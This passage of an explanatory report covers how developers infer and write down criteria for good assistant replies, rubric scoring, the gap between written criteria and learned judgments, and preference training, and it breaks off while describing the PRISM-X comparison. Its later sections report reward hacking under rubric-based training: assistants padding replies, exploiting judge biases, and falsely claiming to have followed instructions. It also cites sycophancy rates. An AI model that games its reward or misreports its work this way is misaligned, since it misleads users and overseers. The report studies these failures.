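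Features can also be drawn from the replies without using people's choices between them. In *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o compared each text with five others and proposed features that set it apart. Software then picked the features that most helped a smaller language model predict the words of the texts. The researchers used the features to predict people's choices only after this selection. On HH-RLHF, 14 such features gave 65.5% accuracy and 50 gave 68.1%, while 14 features written by experts gave 68.9%. On choices between Reddit comments, 14 features gave 65.8%, 50 gave 67.9% and the expert features gave 65.9%.

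Choosing features this way makes it less likely that one is listed only because it matches the choices by chance. But a feature that helps predict a text's wording, such as its topic, may be unrelated to whether people like the text. The researchers also drew the features only from preferred replies, so the method wasn't entirely independent of preferences and could miss a fault that appears mainly in rejected replies.

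### When length hides warmth

Suppose raters judging replies to bad news care about warmth but not length. They choose the warmer of two replies 80% of the time. In 900 of 1,000 pairs, the longer reply is also the warmer one. The developer can count words exactly but uses an LLM judge to identify the warmer reply, and the judge is wrong 30% of the time.

The judge labels the longer reply warmer in 900 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.3 = 660 pairs. The label is correct in 630 of these, so raters choose the longer reply in 630 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2 = 510 of them. The same calculation gives the second row of the table.

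| Reply the judge calls warmer | Pairs | Raters chose the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 660 | 510 (77%) |
| The shorter one | 340 | 230 (68%) |

Raters seem to prefer the longer reply even when the shorter one is warmer. The developer now fits

P(longer reply chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(-(bL + bW × w)))

where w is 1 if the judge calls the longer reply warmer and -1 if it calls the shorter one warmer. The weights are 0.98 for length (bL) and 0.24 for warmth (bW), so length looks four times as important as warmth, although it has no effect at all. This happens because the longer reply really is the warmer one 90% of the time, which makes the word count a better guide to warmth than a judge that is right 70% of the time.

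Collecting more pairs of the same kind would only make the developer more certain of the wrong weights. Testing on held-out choices wouldn't reveal the problem, because length and warmth go together there too, and the model would correctly predict 74% of the choices. The error would appear once the developer rewarded length and the assistant began to write long, cold replies. Length would be a spurious feature, one that predicts the judgments but isn't part of the quality the developer wants.

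### Rewriting one feature at a time

To separate length from warmth, the developer can write replies that differ in only one of them.

| | Cooler | Warmer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 words | "That's unfortunate. What happened?" | "Oh no. What happened?" |
| 11 words | "That's unfortunate. What happened during the presentation that you gave today?" | "Oh no. What happened during the presentation that you gave today?" |

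The raters in the example would choose the warmer reply in either row 80% of the time, but would split evenly between the short and long versions in either column. Comparing all four versions would also show whether length matters more when a reply is cold.

Real rewrites tend to change more than the intended feature. The longer versions here are also stiffer, and a rater might reject them for their stiffness rather than their length. A perfect rewrite would change only the chosen feature and its consequences. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats this as unattainable and uses a language model to write approximations.

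*RATE* (2024) describes a way to reduce the effect of unintended changes when a model rewrites a reply. Suppose a developer has a model make a reply colder, and the model also tidies its grammar. Comparing the original with the colder version would measure both changes together. The developer can instead have the model rewrite the colder version to make it warm again, then compare the two rewrites. The model has tidied both, so their grammar should no longer differ much. The method was designed to test reward models, which can score thousands of rewrites cheaply. To find out what people reward, the developer has to show them the rewrites.

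The preference inferred from a choice can depend heavily on which rewrite a reply is compared with. Sharma and colleagues wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. Persuasive replies that agreed with the user scored higher than brief corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive replies, but lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% therefore came from comparing a detailed reply with a brief one, rather than from a preference for agreement.

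*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on these problems. Once a developer knows that a feature is spurious, rewriting replies in the training data can help remove its influence. *RewardExplainer* (2026) kept the preferred reply in each pair and rewrote the rejected one to add a superficial attraction, such as prestigious language, without improving its substance. Reward models trained on these pairs did better on two tests of bias than models given the same amount of ordinary preference data, and kept most of their general ability.

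### What general readers and experts reward

Weights estimated from everyone's choices may describe few individuals accurately. In Community Alignment, raters on average strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting only this weight for each person based on up to 16 of their conversations slightly improved predictions of their other choices.

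Experience may be one source of such differences. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five datasets in which 101 readers had rated 1,471 stories and film synopses written by people and AI. They measured 17 features of each text and trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader had rated higher. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most in each reader's model.

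Two groups emerged, although the researchers had not told the software who was an expert. General readers mostly fell into one, where sentence length, grammatical complexity, varied vocabulary and ease of reading mattered more. Critics and professional writers mostly fell into the other, where the variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone mattered more. Creative writing students were split between the two. How often readers preferred AI texts also varied widely across four of the datasets:

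| Readers | Texts | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Short film synopses | 57.6% |
| Creative writing students | Comic stories from a single prompt | 23.0% |
| Literary experts | Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Critics and professional writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* and AI stories with the same plots | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues attribute much of this variation to what readers value. But the datasets also differed in their kind of reader, texts and rating forms. The business students compared a small language model's output with lightly edited synopses from public film databases, while the critics in the last row compared AI writing with writing from *The New Yorker*. Expertise and the quality of the human writing rose together, as length and warmth did in the example, so the data can't fully separate their effects. There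 were also only 13 experts. The researchers acknowledge that they would need experiments that change one feature at a time to establish causes. It would also help to have both groups rate the same texts.

A developer could have counsellors and ordinary users compare the same replies to someone sharing bad news. If counsellors prefer replies that ask questions and users prefer replies that reassure, the developer has to decide whose judgment to follow.

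### Asking raters whether they endorse a criterion

Raters' explanations partly agree with criteria inferred from their choices. Some raters for Community Alignment had written down why they preferred a reply, and Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features the autoencoder had found in the same pairs. It judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four strongest features. With four randomly chosen inactive features, the figure was still 33.3%, so many of the matches were probably loose. Three machine learning specialists also reviewed 47 features for the researchers. The specialists found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful for learning what people prefer, but their review does not show whether the raters would endorse them.

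The developer can show raters each inferred criterion with a few pairs that illustrate it, and ask separately whether it describes how they choose and whether an assistant should follow it. The list should include some false criteria, because people in the choice blindness experiments often defended choices they had never made. If raters accept the false criteria as readily as the inferred ones, the developer can learn little from their agreement.

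A rater may also deny following a criterion that controlled rewrites show they follow, as the shoppers denied that position had affected their choice of stockings. The rewrites are then better evidence than the denial of what influences the rater, but they don't show whether the criterion should influence them. Someone who learns that they keep choosing replies with bold headings may say that headings make advice easier to use, in which case the developer can keep the criterion. They may instead be annoyed that the headings swayed them, which is a good reason to stop rewarding headings.

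## Writing criteria down and measuring what they leave out

Once raters have endorsed a criterion, the developer has to write it down so that an LLM judge, or the assistant itself, can apply it to new conversations. A criterion such as "Don't rush into advice" doesn't specify how soon is too soon. Spangher and colleagues have measured how much of people's preferences written criteria miss, though not for conversations with an assistant.

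### Forms a specification can take

A developer could specify a good reply to the bad-day message in several ways.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Don't give advice unless the user asks for it | Wrong for a user who has to present again in an hour |
| Weighted rubric | 5 points for acknowledging the distress, 3 for inviting the user to say more | A stilted reply can earn full marks |
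| General principle | Attend to the user's circumstances | Doesn't settle what the circumstances call for |
| Worked example | The short reply next to the list of tips, marked as better | The reader has to guess which difference matters |
| Description of character | The assistant is curious and tactful | People disagree about what a tactful assistant would write |

People still have to interpret rules, even though rules look the most precise. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

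Large developers combine several of these forms in a model spec, a public document about how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on how to write one. OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules that users can't override, defaults that they can change, lists of considerations for unclear cases, and short examples that usually pair a good reply with a bad one (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Tone is one of the easiest defaults to change. In an earlier version (OpenAI, 2025), a user's request for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing, while users can override truthfulness only by asking explicitly. OpenAI also uses the spec's short examples to demonstrate tone and style, which it calls "difficult to convey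 in prose".

Older versions of the Spec gave more detail about style. In one, OpenAI described the default as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and included a separate section on formatting. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules in October 2026 and reorganised the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to people's circumstances and following social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

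Collins would probably expect referring to norms to work better than trying to list them, since he doubts that people can fully spell out collective knowledge. But a reader of the Spec can't learn from the word "norms" when an assistant should move from sympathy to advice. The model has to learn that from its training data or from people's judgments.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI removed too much. He argues that the old Spec's sections on loving humanity and being curious were never matters of style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader how to handle difficult cases. Developers who write examples for a conversation rubric could make the same mistake. Comparing two kind replies that differ in timing could show where the boundary lies, whereas comparing a rude reply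 with a kind one teaches very little.

The new Spec asks the model to consider what users might think after reflection, as well as what they seem to want now. In one passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will later decide as a decision the user has already made.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on describing character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. *Character training*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, says Anthropic added "character training" with Claude 3, hoping to develop traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes how someone got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce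 a document that Anthropic had apparently trained into the model rather than supplied as instructions in each conversation. For replies to bad news, a developer using this approach trains the assistant to take an interest in what happened and relies on it to find the right words, rather than setting a length.

Neither kind of document guarantees the behaviour it describes. In a study that Willison quotes, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people wanted personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

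In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models against an earlier version of the Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 of its clauses. An LLM judge used the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric for that conversation to score compliance from 1 to 7, with 6 and 7 counting as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. In theory the judge should have needed only the Spec, but Guo and Wolfe found that the rubrics made its verdicts more accurate. The scores don't measure whether people liked the replies.

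### Scoring a reply with a rubric

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score each quality separately, from atomic rubrics, which ask only yes-or-no questions. An analytic rubric might give a reply 4 out of 5 for tact, while an atomic one might ask whether the reply acknowledges the user's distress. The usual score for an atomic rubric, given by Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, is

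score = (w1v1 + w2v2 + ...)/(sum of the positive weights)

Here w1 is the weight of the first criterion, and v1 is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Tkachenko and colleagues give critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1.

Suppose a developer uses these weights to compare the short reply "Oh no, in front of everyone. What happened?" with the more formal "I'm sorry that your presentation was distressing. Please tell me more. I can help you prepare for the next one."

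| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Formal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's distress | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Invites the user to say more | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Offers help | 3 | No | Yes |
| Has fewer than 40 words | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 12/12 = 1 |

If most raters prefer the short reply because the formal one sounds like customer service, the rubric ranks the two replies the wrong way round. Changing the weights won't help, because the formal reply meets every criterion that the short one does and will score higher with any positive weights. The developer could add "sounds like a form letter" with a weight of -4, which would lower the formal reply's score to 8/12, or 0.67. This puts the short reply first, but the judge now has to recognise a form letter without guidance from the rubric.

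Tkachenko and colleagues recommend criteria that are unambiguous, test one thing at a time and make sense on their own. They advise against criteria that are too subjective or complex for a simple judge to grade reliably. These rules make scores more consistent, but they could exclude tact and timing, which are much of what a developer wants to improve in conversation. Their judge sees only the reply and one criterion, not the user's message. For example, "In front of everyone" is a good reply to a user who froze during a presentation, but a criterion that rewarded it would have to describe that situation.

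### Comparing written criteria with learned judgments

To find out how much written criteria miss, Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments of them. They created 42 prediction tasks from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They used decisions people had already made instead of asking raters for opinions. Examples include whether a conference accepted a paper, whether editors put an article on their homepage, and how many readers upvoted a story on Reddit.

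They compared three models on these tasks:

- A model limited to programmed checks, such as whether a code change makes failing tests pass.
- A model that also uses written criteria scored by an LLM judge, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud.
- A full model that reads the text itself and learns from the judgments, usually with the other scores as extra information.

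All three predicted the judgments using Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The articulability gap is how much better the full model predicts the judgments than the model limited to checks and written criteria does.

Spangher and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen successful text a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For story upvotes, checks and written criteria achieved 0.665 and the full model achieved 0.792. The articulated share is the first model's improvement over guessing divided by the second's:

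(0.665 - 0.5)/(0.792 - 0.5) = 0.165/0.292 = 57%

This doesn't mean that readers could explain 57% of their reasons. The full model may also have missed things that readers care about, in which case the criteria capture less than 57% of the whole preference.

The comparison would be unfair if the researchers had overlooked useful criteria. They searched for criteria automatically in repeated rounds and used capture-recapture to estimate how many they had missed. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They tag the fish they catch, release them, and see how many in the next catch already have tags. If nearly all of them do, few fish remain uncaught. Similarly, if a new round of searching turns up mostly familiar criteria, there are probably few left to find.

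Let μ be the share of proposals in the latest round that are new, and G the improvement in AUC from that round. The estimated value of all the missing criteria is

G × μ/(1 - μ)

If 20% of the proposals in a round are new and the round improved AUC by 0.01, the missing criteria would add 0.01 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.0025, the same total as if each further round added a fifth as much as the one before. For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668.

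The estimate assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested the estimate by pretending to stop at 30 earlier points in their searches, and it held every time. Capture-recapture can still miss a criterion that no search would propose. But to close the gap for stories, that criterion would have to add about 0.124 to the AUC, more than twice the combined gain from the last 136 criteria.

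The full model could also have an unfair advantage if it relies on spurious features. For example, stories posted at a busy time of day might get more upvotes. Horror prompts might attract both first-person stories and upvotes, which would make first-person writing look more popular than it is. Spangher and colleagues looked for such features by scrambling texts to see whether a model could still predict the outcome, checking which features stopped mattering once they accounted for others, and asking a language model which ones had nothing to do with quality. They tested these methods by planting false clues, including a footnote mark in 55% of successful jokes and 15% of unsuccessful ones, and the methods detected every planted clue.

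They deleted some spurious features from the texts, such as links and signatures. For very common features, they compared only similar texts, such as stories of about the same length. For the rest, they predicted a model's score from the spurious features alone and subtracted that prediction from the actual score. If a story scores 0.70 and its genre and posting time alone predict 0.62, the corrected score is 0.08. These corrections can also remove genuine quality. People may like a reply to bad news partly because it is short, and comparing only replies of equal length would hide that.

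### Where the gap is largest

Spangher and colleagues report that checks and written criteria capture at least 85% of the full model's improvement over guessing in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Individual tasks vary more, and some in mathematics and coding have gaps of 26% and 28%.

| Judgment | Articulated share |
|---|---|
| Places on best-of lists for stories | No gap |
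| Upvotes for jokes on Reddit | About 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Upvotes for stories on Reddit | 57% |

The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Programmed checks captured little of it, but written criteria captured most of what the full model had learned. For Reddit jokes, the strongest criteria were how likely people were to share the joke and whether it misled the reader before a reveal.

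The criterion about sharing explains very little, because a judge applying it has to predict popularity, and can do that only if it has already learned what people find funny. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as articulable depends on the judge. If a conversation rubric included "the user would feel understood", a strong LLM judge might apply it well, but a person would learn very little from it about how to write the reply.

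The gap was generally smallest for prizes and other expert selections, and largest for community votes. Across 28 tasks, it was larger where more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. It might also arise because a large crowd contains groups with different tastes, which a single list of criteria can't represent. The researchers tested this by building separate models for subfields in eight tasks, but this didn't close the gap. Differences between individual readers that don't follow subfields might still explain it.

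Two people also read texts that scored high under the full model but not under the written criteria. They found clear writing, twists and novelty, but often struggled to describe these qualities further. Novelty depends on what other people have written. The full model was trained on thousands of other stories, while the judge scored each text against one criterion at a time. Part of the gap may therefore come from what the judge had read rather than from the limits of language. Spangher and colleagues count such familiarity with a field as part of what people learn by belonging to it.

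### What happens when each model picks a favourite

A developer needs to choose between replies to the same message, so overall accuracy matters less than which reply a model ranks first. Spangher and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks where people had chosen among several texts, such as answers to one question. In 13 of them, the full model matched people's choices more often than the written criteria did. The difference was 6.1 percentage points for stories and 17.1 for paper citations.

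Spangher and colleagues also had both models rank AI-generated stories, along with human stories written for the same prompts. On average, the full model's top-ranked story came at about the 70th percentile of the ranking by written criteria, while the top-ranked story by written criteria came at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. The researchers explain that the full model can use the written criteria, so its top-ranked stories tend to meet them, whereas the model limited to written criteria has no information about anything else. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

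This is weaker evidence than the results on texts that people had judged. Nobody compared the generated stories, so we don't know which favourites readers would like. The full model usually received the criteria scores directly, so some asymmetry is unsurprising.

One example also complicates the explanation. For a prompt about a necromancer, the written criteria favoured a scene with plenty of dialogue that met every criterion for escalation and payoff but neither of the two for voice. The full model favoured a first-person account with the opposite scores. The written criteria already covered voice, so this disagreement was at least partly about how much voice should count.

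### How far to trust the size of the gap

The 57% figure for stories depends heavily on how one treats spurious features. As Spangher and colleagues removed more of them, the full model's AUC fell from 0.79 towards an estimated limit of 0.73. The calculation therefore appears to compare a full model that benefits from spurious features (0.792) with a written-criteria model that does not (0.665). When the written-criteria model could also use spurious features, its AUC rose to 0.69.

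| Comparison for story upvotes | Written criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Both models can use spurious features | 0.69 | 0.79 | 66% |
| Neither model can, at the estimated limits | 0.668 | 0.73 | 73% |
| The same, with an ideal judge | 0.699 | 0.73 | 87% |

The last row adds 0.031, the largest improvement Spangher and colleagues estimate for any task with the best possible judge. This deliberately favors written criteria, since the improvement for stories may be smaller. The gap shrinks from 43% to 13% but remains in every row. Spangher and colleagues give a range of 34% to 43% for this task, which matches the first two rows.

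They have good answers to some other objections. Combining the criteria in different ways made no difference to accuracy. When they removed the part of the full model's scores that the criteria could predict, the remainder still accounted for 85% of the gap. The gap was no larger for texts that Llama might have seen before they trained it on the judgments, which suggests that memorised texts don't explain it.

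The small size of the trained model could bias the result in either direction. A larger model might learn more from the texts and widen the gap, or a better judge might apply the criteria more skilfully and narrow it. The researchers tested judges of different sizes and estimated the effect of improving them further, but this estimate is less convincing than a test with a much stronger model would be.

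Popularity is also a poor measure of quality. A paper can collect citations because its topic is fashionable, and readers may upvote a story because others already have. Spangher and colleagues define quality by what each field rewards, and they control for dozens of variables such as topic, venue and year. They also prefer real-life decisions because people who are being observed tend to fall back on reasons they can state. These are sensible reasons to use the data, but they don't show that upvotes measure the quality of a conversation. Even two rewards in the same field can measure different things, since the criteria that predict citations agreed only moderately with those that predict prizes (a correlation of 0.47).

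For developers, the most important limitation is that none of the texts are conversations with an assistant. Unlike a story, which has many readers, a reply to someone who has had a bad day is meant for that person, and its quality depends on what they have just written. Earlier results suggest that the gap also varies for AI replies. Sharma and colleagues' written features predicted choices about as well as a reward model, while the features that Movva and colleagues extracted did much worse than one on some datasets.

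Spangher and colleagues also did not train an assistant on either signal, which they leave to future work. Their results show that someone using written criteria would sometimes choose a different text, but they do not show how far an assistant would drift if a developer rewarded those choices thousands of times.

### When a rubric is enough

Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap for each task, relying on prompts and rubrics where it is small, and considering more human involvement where it is large. A developer can measure the gap with ordinary comparisons of AI replies by fitting the rubric's weights to some of the choices, training a reward model on the same choices, and testing both on new ones. Guessing would predict 50% of the new choices, so if the rubric predicts 66% and the reward model 70%, the rubric achieves 16/20, or 80%, of the reward model's improvement over guessing.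 By repeating some comparisons, the developer can also estimate how much the reward model itself misses.

A small gap doesn't guarantee that a rubric will work for choosing between replies of similar quality. Spangher and colleagues found a smaller gap for accepted mathematics answers than for votes on answers, but using written criteria to pick the best answer reduced accuracy by 6.8 percentage points for accepted answers and only 1.4 for votes. The developer should therefore test the rubric on the kind of choice it will be used for, such as picking the best of eight polite replies.

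A rubric is usually enough for faults that people can name and a judge can recognise, such as getting the user's name wrong, ignoring a request for brevity or inventing a fact. It is also the right tool when the developer has decided to overrule raters. For example, a criterion against flattery may predict raters' choices badly because they enjoy flattery, but training on more of those choices would undo the developer's decision to discourage it.

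When the rubric and the raters disagree without such a reason, the developer should look at the pairs involved. If raters can say what is missing, the developer can add a criterion. If they can recognise it but not describe it, as with the form letter, a few pairs of good and bad replies will probably help the judge more than a longer definition. If neither works, the developer needs to keep using people's choices directly. For the bad-day message, the developer can use the rubric to reject replies that ignore the user's distress, and a reward model trained on comparisons to rank the rest.

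## Training an assistant when the criteria are incomplete

A rubric that misses part of what people want can still pick the better of two existing replies most of the time. It is less reliable for training, because the assistant writes new replies and learns whatever raises its score. If a rubric for replies to bad news doesn't cover whether they sound like form letters, training may produce more replies that do. The damage depends on which signal the developer trains on and how strongly the developer optimizes for it.

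### What each training signal can carry

A reward model trained on comparisons can learn preferences that nobody has written down, such as favoring replies that let the user finish a story, as long as raters compared replies that differed in that way. It also learns spurious features, so the assistant may raise its score by writing longer replies or adding lists.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The developer adjusts the assistant itself to reduce this loss for each pair:

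loss = -log σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) - β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

A is the reply the rater chose and B is the other one. π(A) is the probability that the assistant would write A in answer to the prompt, π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model would, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(-x)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. In effect, a reply's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied its probability.

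Before training, the two models are identical, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A half the time. To predict 73%, the scores must differ by 1. If β is 0.1, A has to become about 22,000 times as likely relative to B. If A has 60 words and B's probability stays the same, each word in A has to become only about 18% more likely on average. With a β of 0.5, each word has to become only about 3% more likely, so a higher β keeps the assistant closer to the starting model.

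DPO can learn the same unstated preferences as a reward model, and the same spurious features. It also has two weaknesses of its own. The loss depends only on the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even as the preferred reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability drops by a larger proportion. And standard DPO learns from a fixed set of replies, so if the assistant develops a bad habit that none of them contain, nothing in the data corrects it.

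Rubric scores depend on both the criteria and how the LLM judge interprets them. If a criterion is vague, the judge can apply its own standards, which may differ from the raters'. An assistant can also raise its score without improving its conversations, either by meeting only the literal wording of the criteria or by getting the judge to mark them as met when they aren't.

When a judge compares two replies using written principles, nobody has to foresee every criterion. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an LLM judge lists how two replies differ, then uses general principles to write weighted criteria for that pair. The judge scores the pair on each criterion from -2 to 2, and software takes the weighted average.

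Comparing the short reply to the bad-day message with the more formal one, the judge might write the criteria "sounds like a friend" (weight 3, verdict 2) and "offers help" (weight 2, verdict -1). The short reply's score is the weighted average of the verdicts, (6 - 2)/5 = 0.8. The training signal can reflect only differences that the judge notices and values, and an assistant can still exploit whatever impresses the judge.

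Developers can also combine several kinds of feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. A reward model trained on their choices supplied the main score. For each message, a model wrote several replies, and the developers trained the assistant to copy the highest-scoring one if it was good enough. They then used DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems, and applied reinforcement learning after that.

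Other models predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or click a thumbs-up. These signals can reveal dullness that annotators miss, but they were noisy, so the team used them only to select examples. Users may also keep talking to a character because it flatters them, and an assistant can exploit flattery in the same way.

### Results of training on rubrics

Much of the research on rubric training concerns medicine and science. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. An LLM judge used the criteria to score 16 answers to the question, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. On a test of medical conversations, an assistant trained on overall scores without a rubric scored 23.9%, and one trained with rubrics scored 35.9%. Training with human-written rubrics gave a similar result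 (34.8%), while training with rubrics the model wrote without seeing a reference answer gave a lower one (32.0%). Physicians wrote the test's criteria, but a language model applied them.

Two of their other results may matter more for conversation. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, worked less well than criteria for each question. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score worked best, which may be because the judge could consider how the parts fit together.

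Jia and colleagues trained the same large assistant with an ordinary reward model and with their pairwise judge. The pairwise judge raised the average score on five tests from 68.4 to 71.3. Almost three quarters of that gain came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the score fell from 82.2 to 81.2. Jia and colleagues also saw richer emotional expression and clearer opinions in the assistant's replies, but this is their own reading of examples and doesn't show that users liked the change.

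*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another, the judge, to apply them. After a warm-up on labels from a stronger model, the two take turns training on ordinary comparisons between replies. The rubric writer earns a reward when its criteria lead the judge to score the preferred reply higher, and the judge earns one when its scores match people's choices. The judge scores each criterion by subtracting its probability of "false" from its probability of "true", so two replies that both acknowledge the user's distress might get 0.9 and 0.4 instead of tying. On one benchmark, this method correctly ranked 98 of 140 pairs that would otherwise have tied, compared with 63 for random numbers.

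They then used the scores to train a small assistant by reinforcement learning and tested it on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares replies to general requests.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Ordinary reward model (Skywork) | 50.5% | 45.6% |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 50.9% | 49.3% |

The two training methods look equally good until the comparison adjusts for length. Jiang and colleagues also used a version of DPO to raise the assistant's score on creative tasks from 50.1 to 56.4, although an earlier rubric method reached 57.0. Their assistant scored highest of those they compared on a separate creative writing benchmark. Language models judged these writing tests, so the results show that rubrics can improve writing by a model's standards, but they don't yet show that readers would find it better.

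Training with a judge that predicts preferences well can still produce a bad assistant. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, used reinforcement learning with Rubric-ARM, the most accurate of the earlier rubric judges they tested. The assistant's score on Arena-Hard, another test with an LLM judge, rose by 9.1 points, but only by 2.5 after adjustment for style. It also became worse at following precise instructions. In 56 of 541 replies, it explicitly claimed to have done what the user asked, compared with one reply from the starting model. In a conversation, an assistant might similarly end a reply to bad news by saying that it has responded with empathy. Liu and Wang's own judge can run a program to count words, so claiming to have met a word limit doesn't affect that check, but a program can't measure tact in the same way.

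They also found that training a rubric writer to predict preferences made its rubrics less like those of experts. The trained writer's rubrics had fewer explicit requirements and more general qualities such as accuracy. Developers should therefore reread a rubric after tuning it to match raters' choices.

### Why more training can make replies worse

Over-optimization occurs when an assistant's score keeps rising but its replies get worse. Suppose a rubric for replies to bad news gives one point for each of eight helpful things, such as acknowledging the distress, asking a question and offering a tip. Each adds 4 points to the reply's value to the user, but including n of them creates clutter that subtracts n²/2 points from that value. The rubric ignores the clutter.

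| Things included | Rubric score | Benefit to the user | Cost of clutter | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

If the assistant's replies include between one and four things before training, a higher rubric score always means a better reply, and the rubric would look perfect in a test on those replies. Training then pushes the assistant past four things, until it gets full marks for replies that are worth nothing to the user. A better judge wouldn't help, because the judge has counted correctly throughout.

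Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found a similar result in medicine (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained a small model on rubric scores from a strong judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with the starting model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less concise (-2.91), less relevant (-1.10) and less accurate (-0.85).

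In these rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to including something in the answer, and only about 9% to being correct or avoiding a fault. It's easier to list what a good reply contains than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their analysis is correlational and that they used models as judges. Still, rubrics for conversation could easily have the same imbalance, since "invites the user to say more" is easier to write down than everything that makes a reply stilted.

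Judges also make mistakes that the assistant can learn to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out over many replies, but training can increase the bias. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker judge and examined the criteria it newly credited at each stage. In medicine, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. In about a third of all such errors, a criterion required two things and the answer did only one. A developer should therefore split "acknowledges the distress and asks what happened" into two criteria.

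### Testing preference training on the people who supplied the preferences

The best evidence from human judges comes from PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues had the 530 returning PRISM participants, from 52 countries, compare four models without knowing which was which. Two years had passed since the original study. The models were as follows:

- The base model was Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it.
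- The prompted model was Llama with a description of the participant in its instructions. Some participants got a version with only their demographics, and others got a summary that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data. Some versions used a 70-billion-parameter Llama.
- For the pooled model, the researchers trained the base model with DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences.
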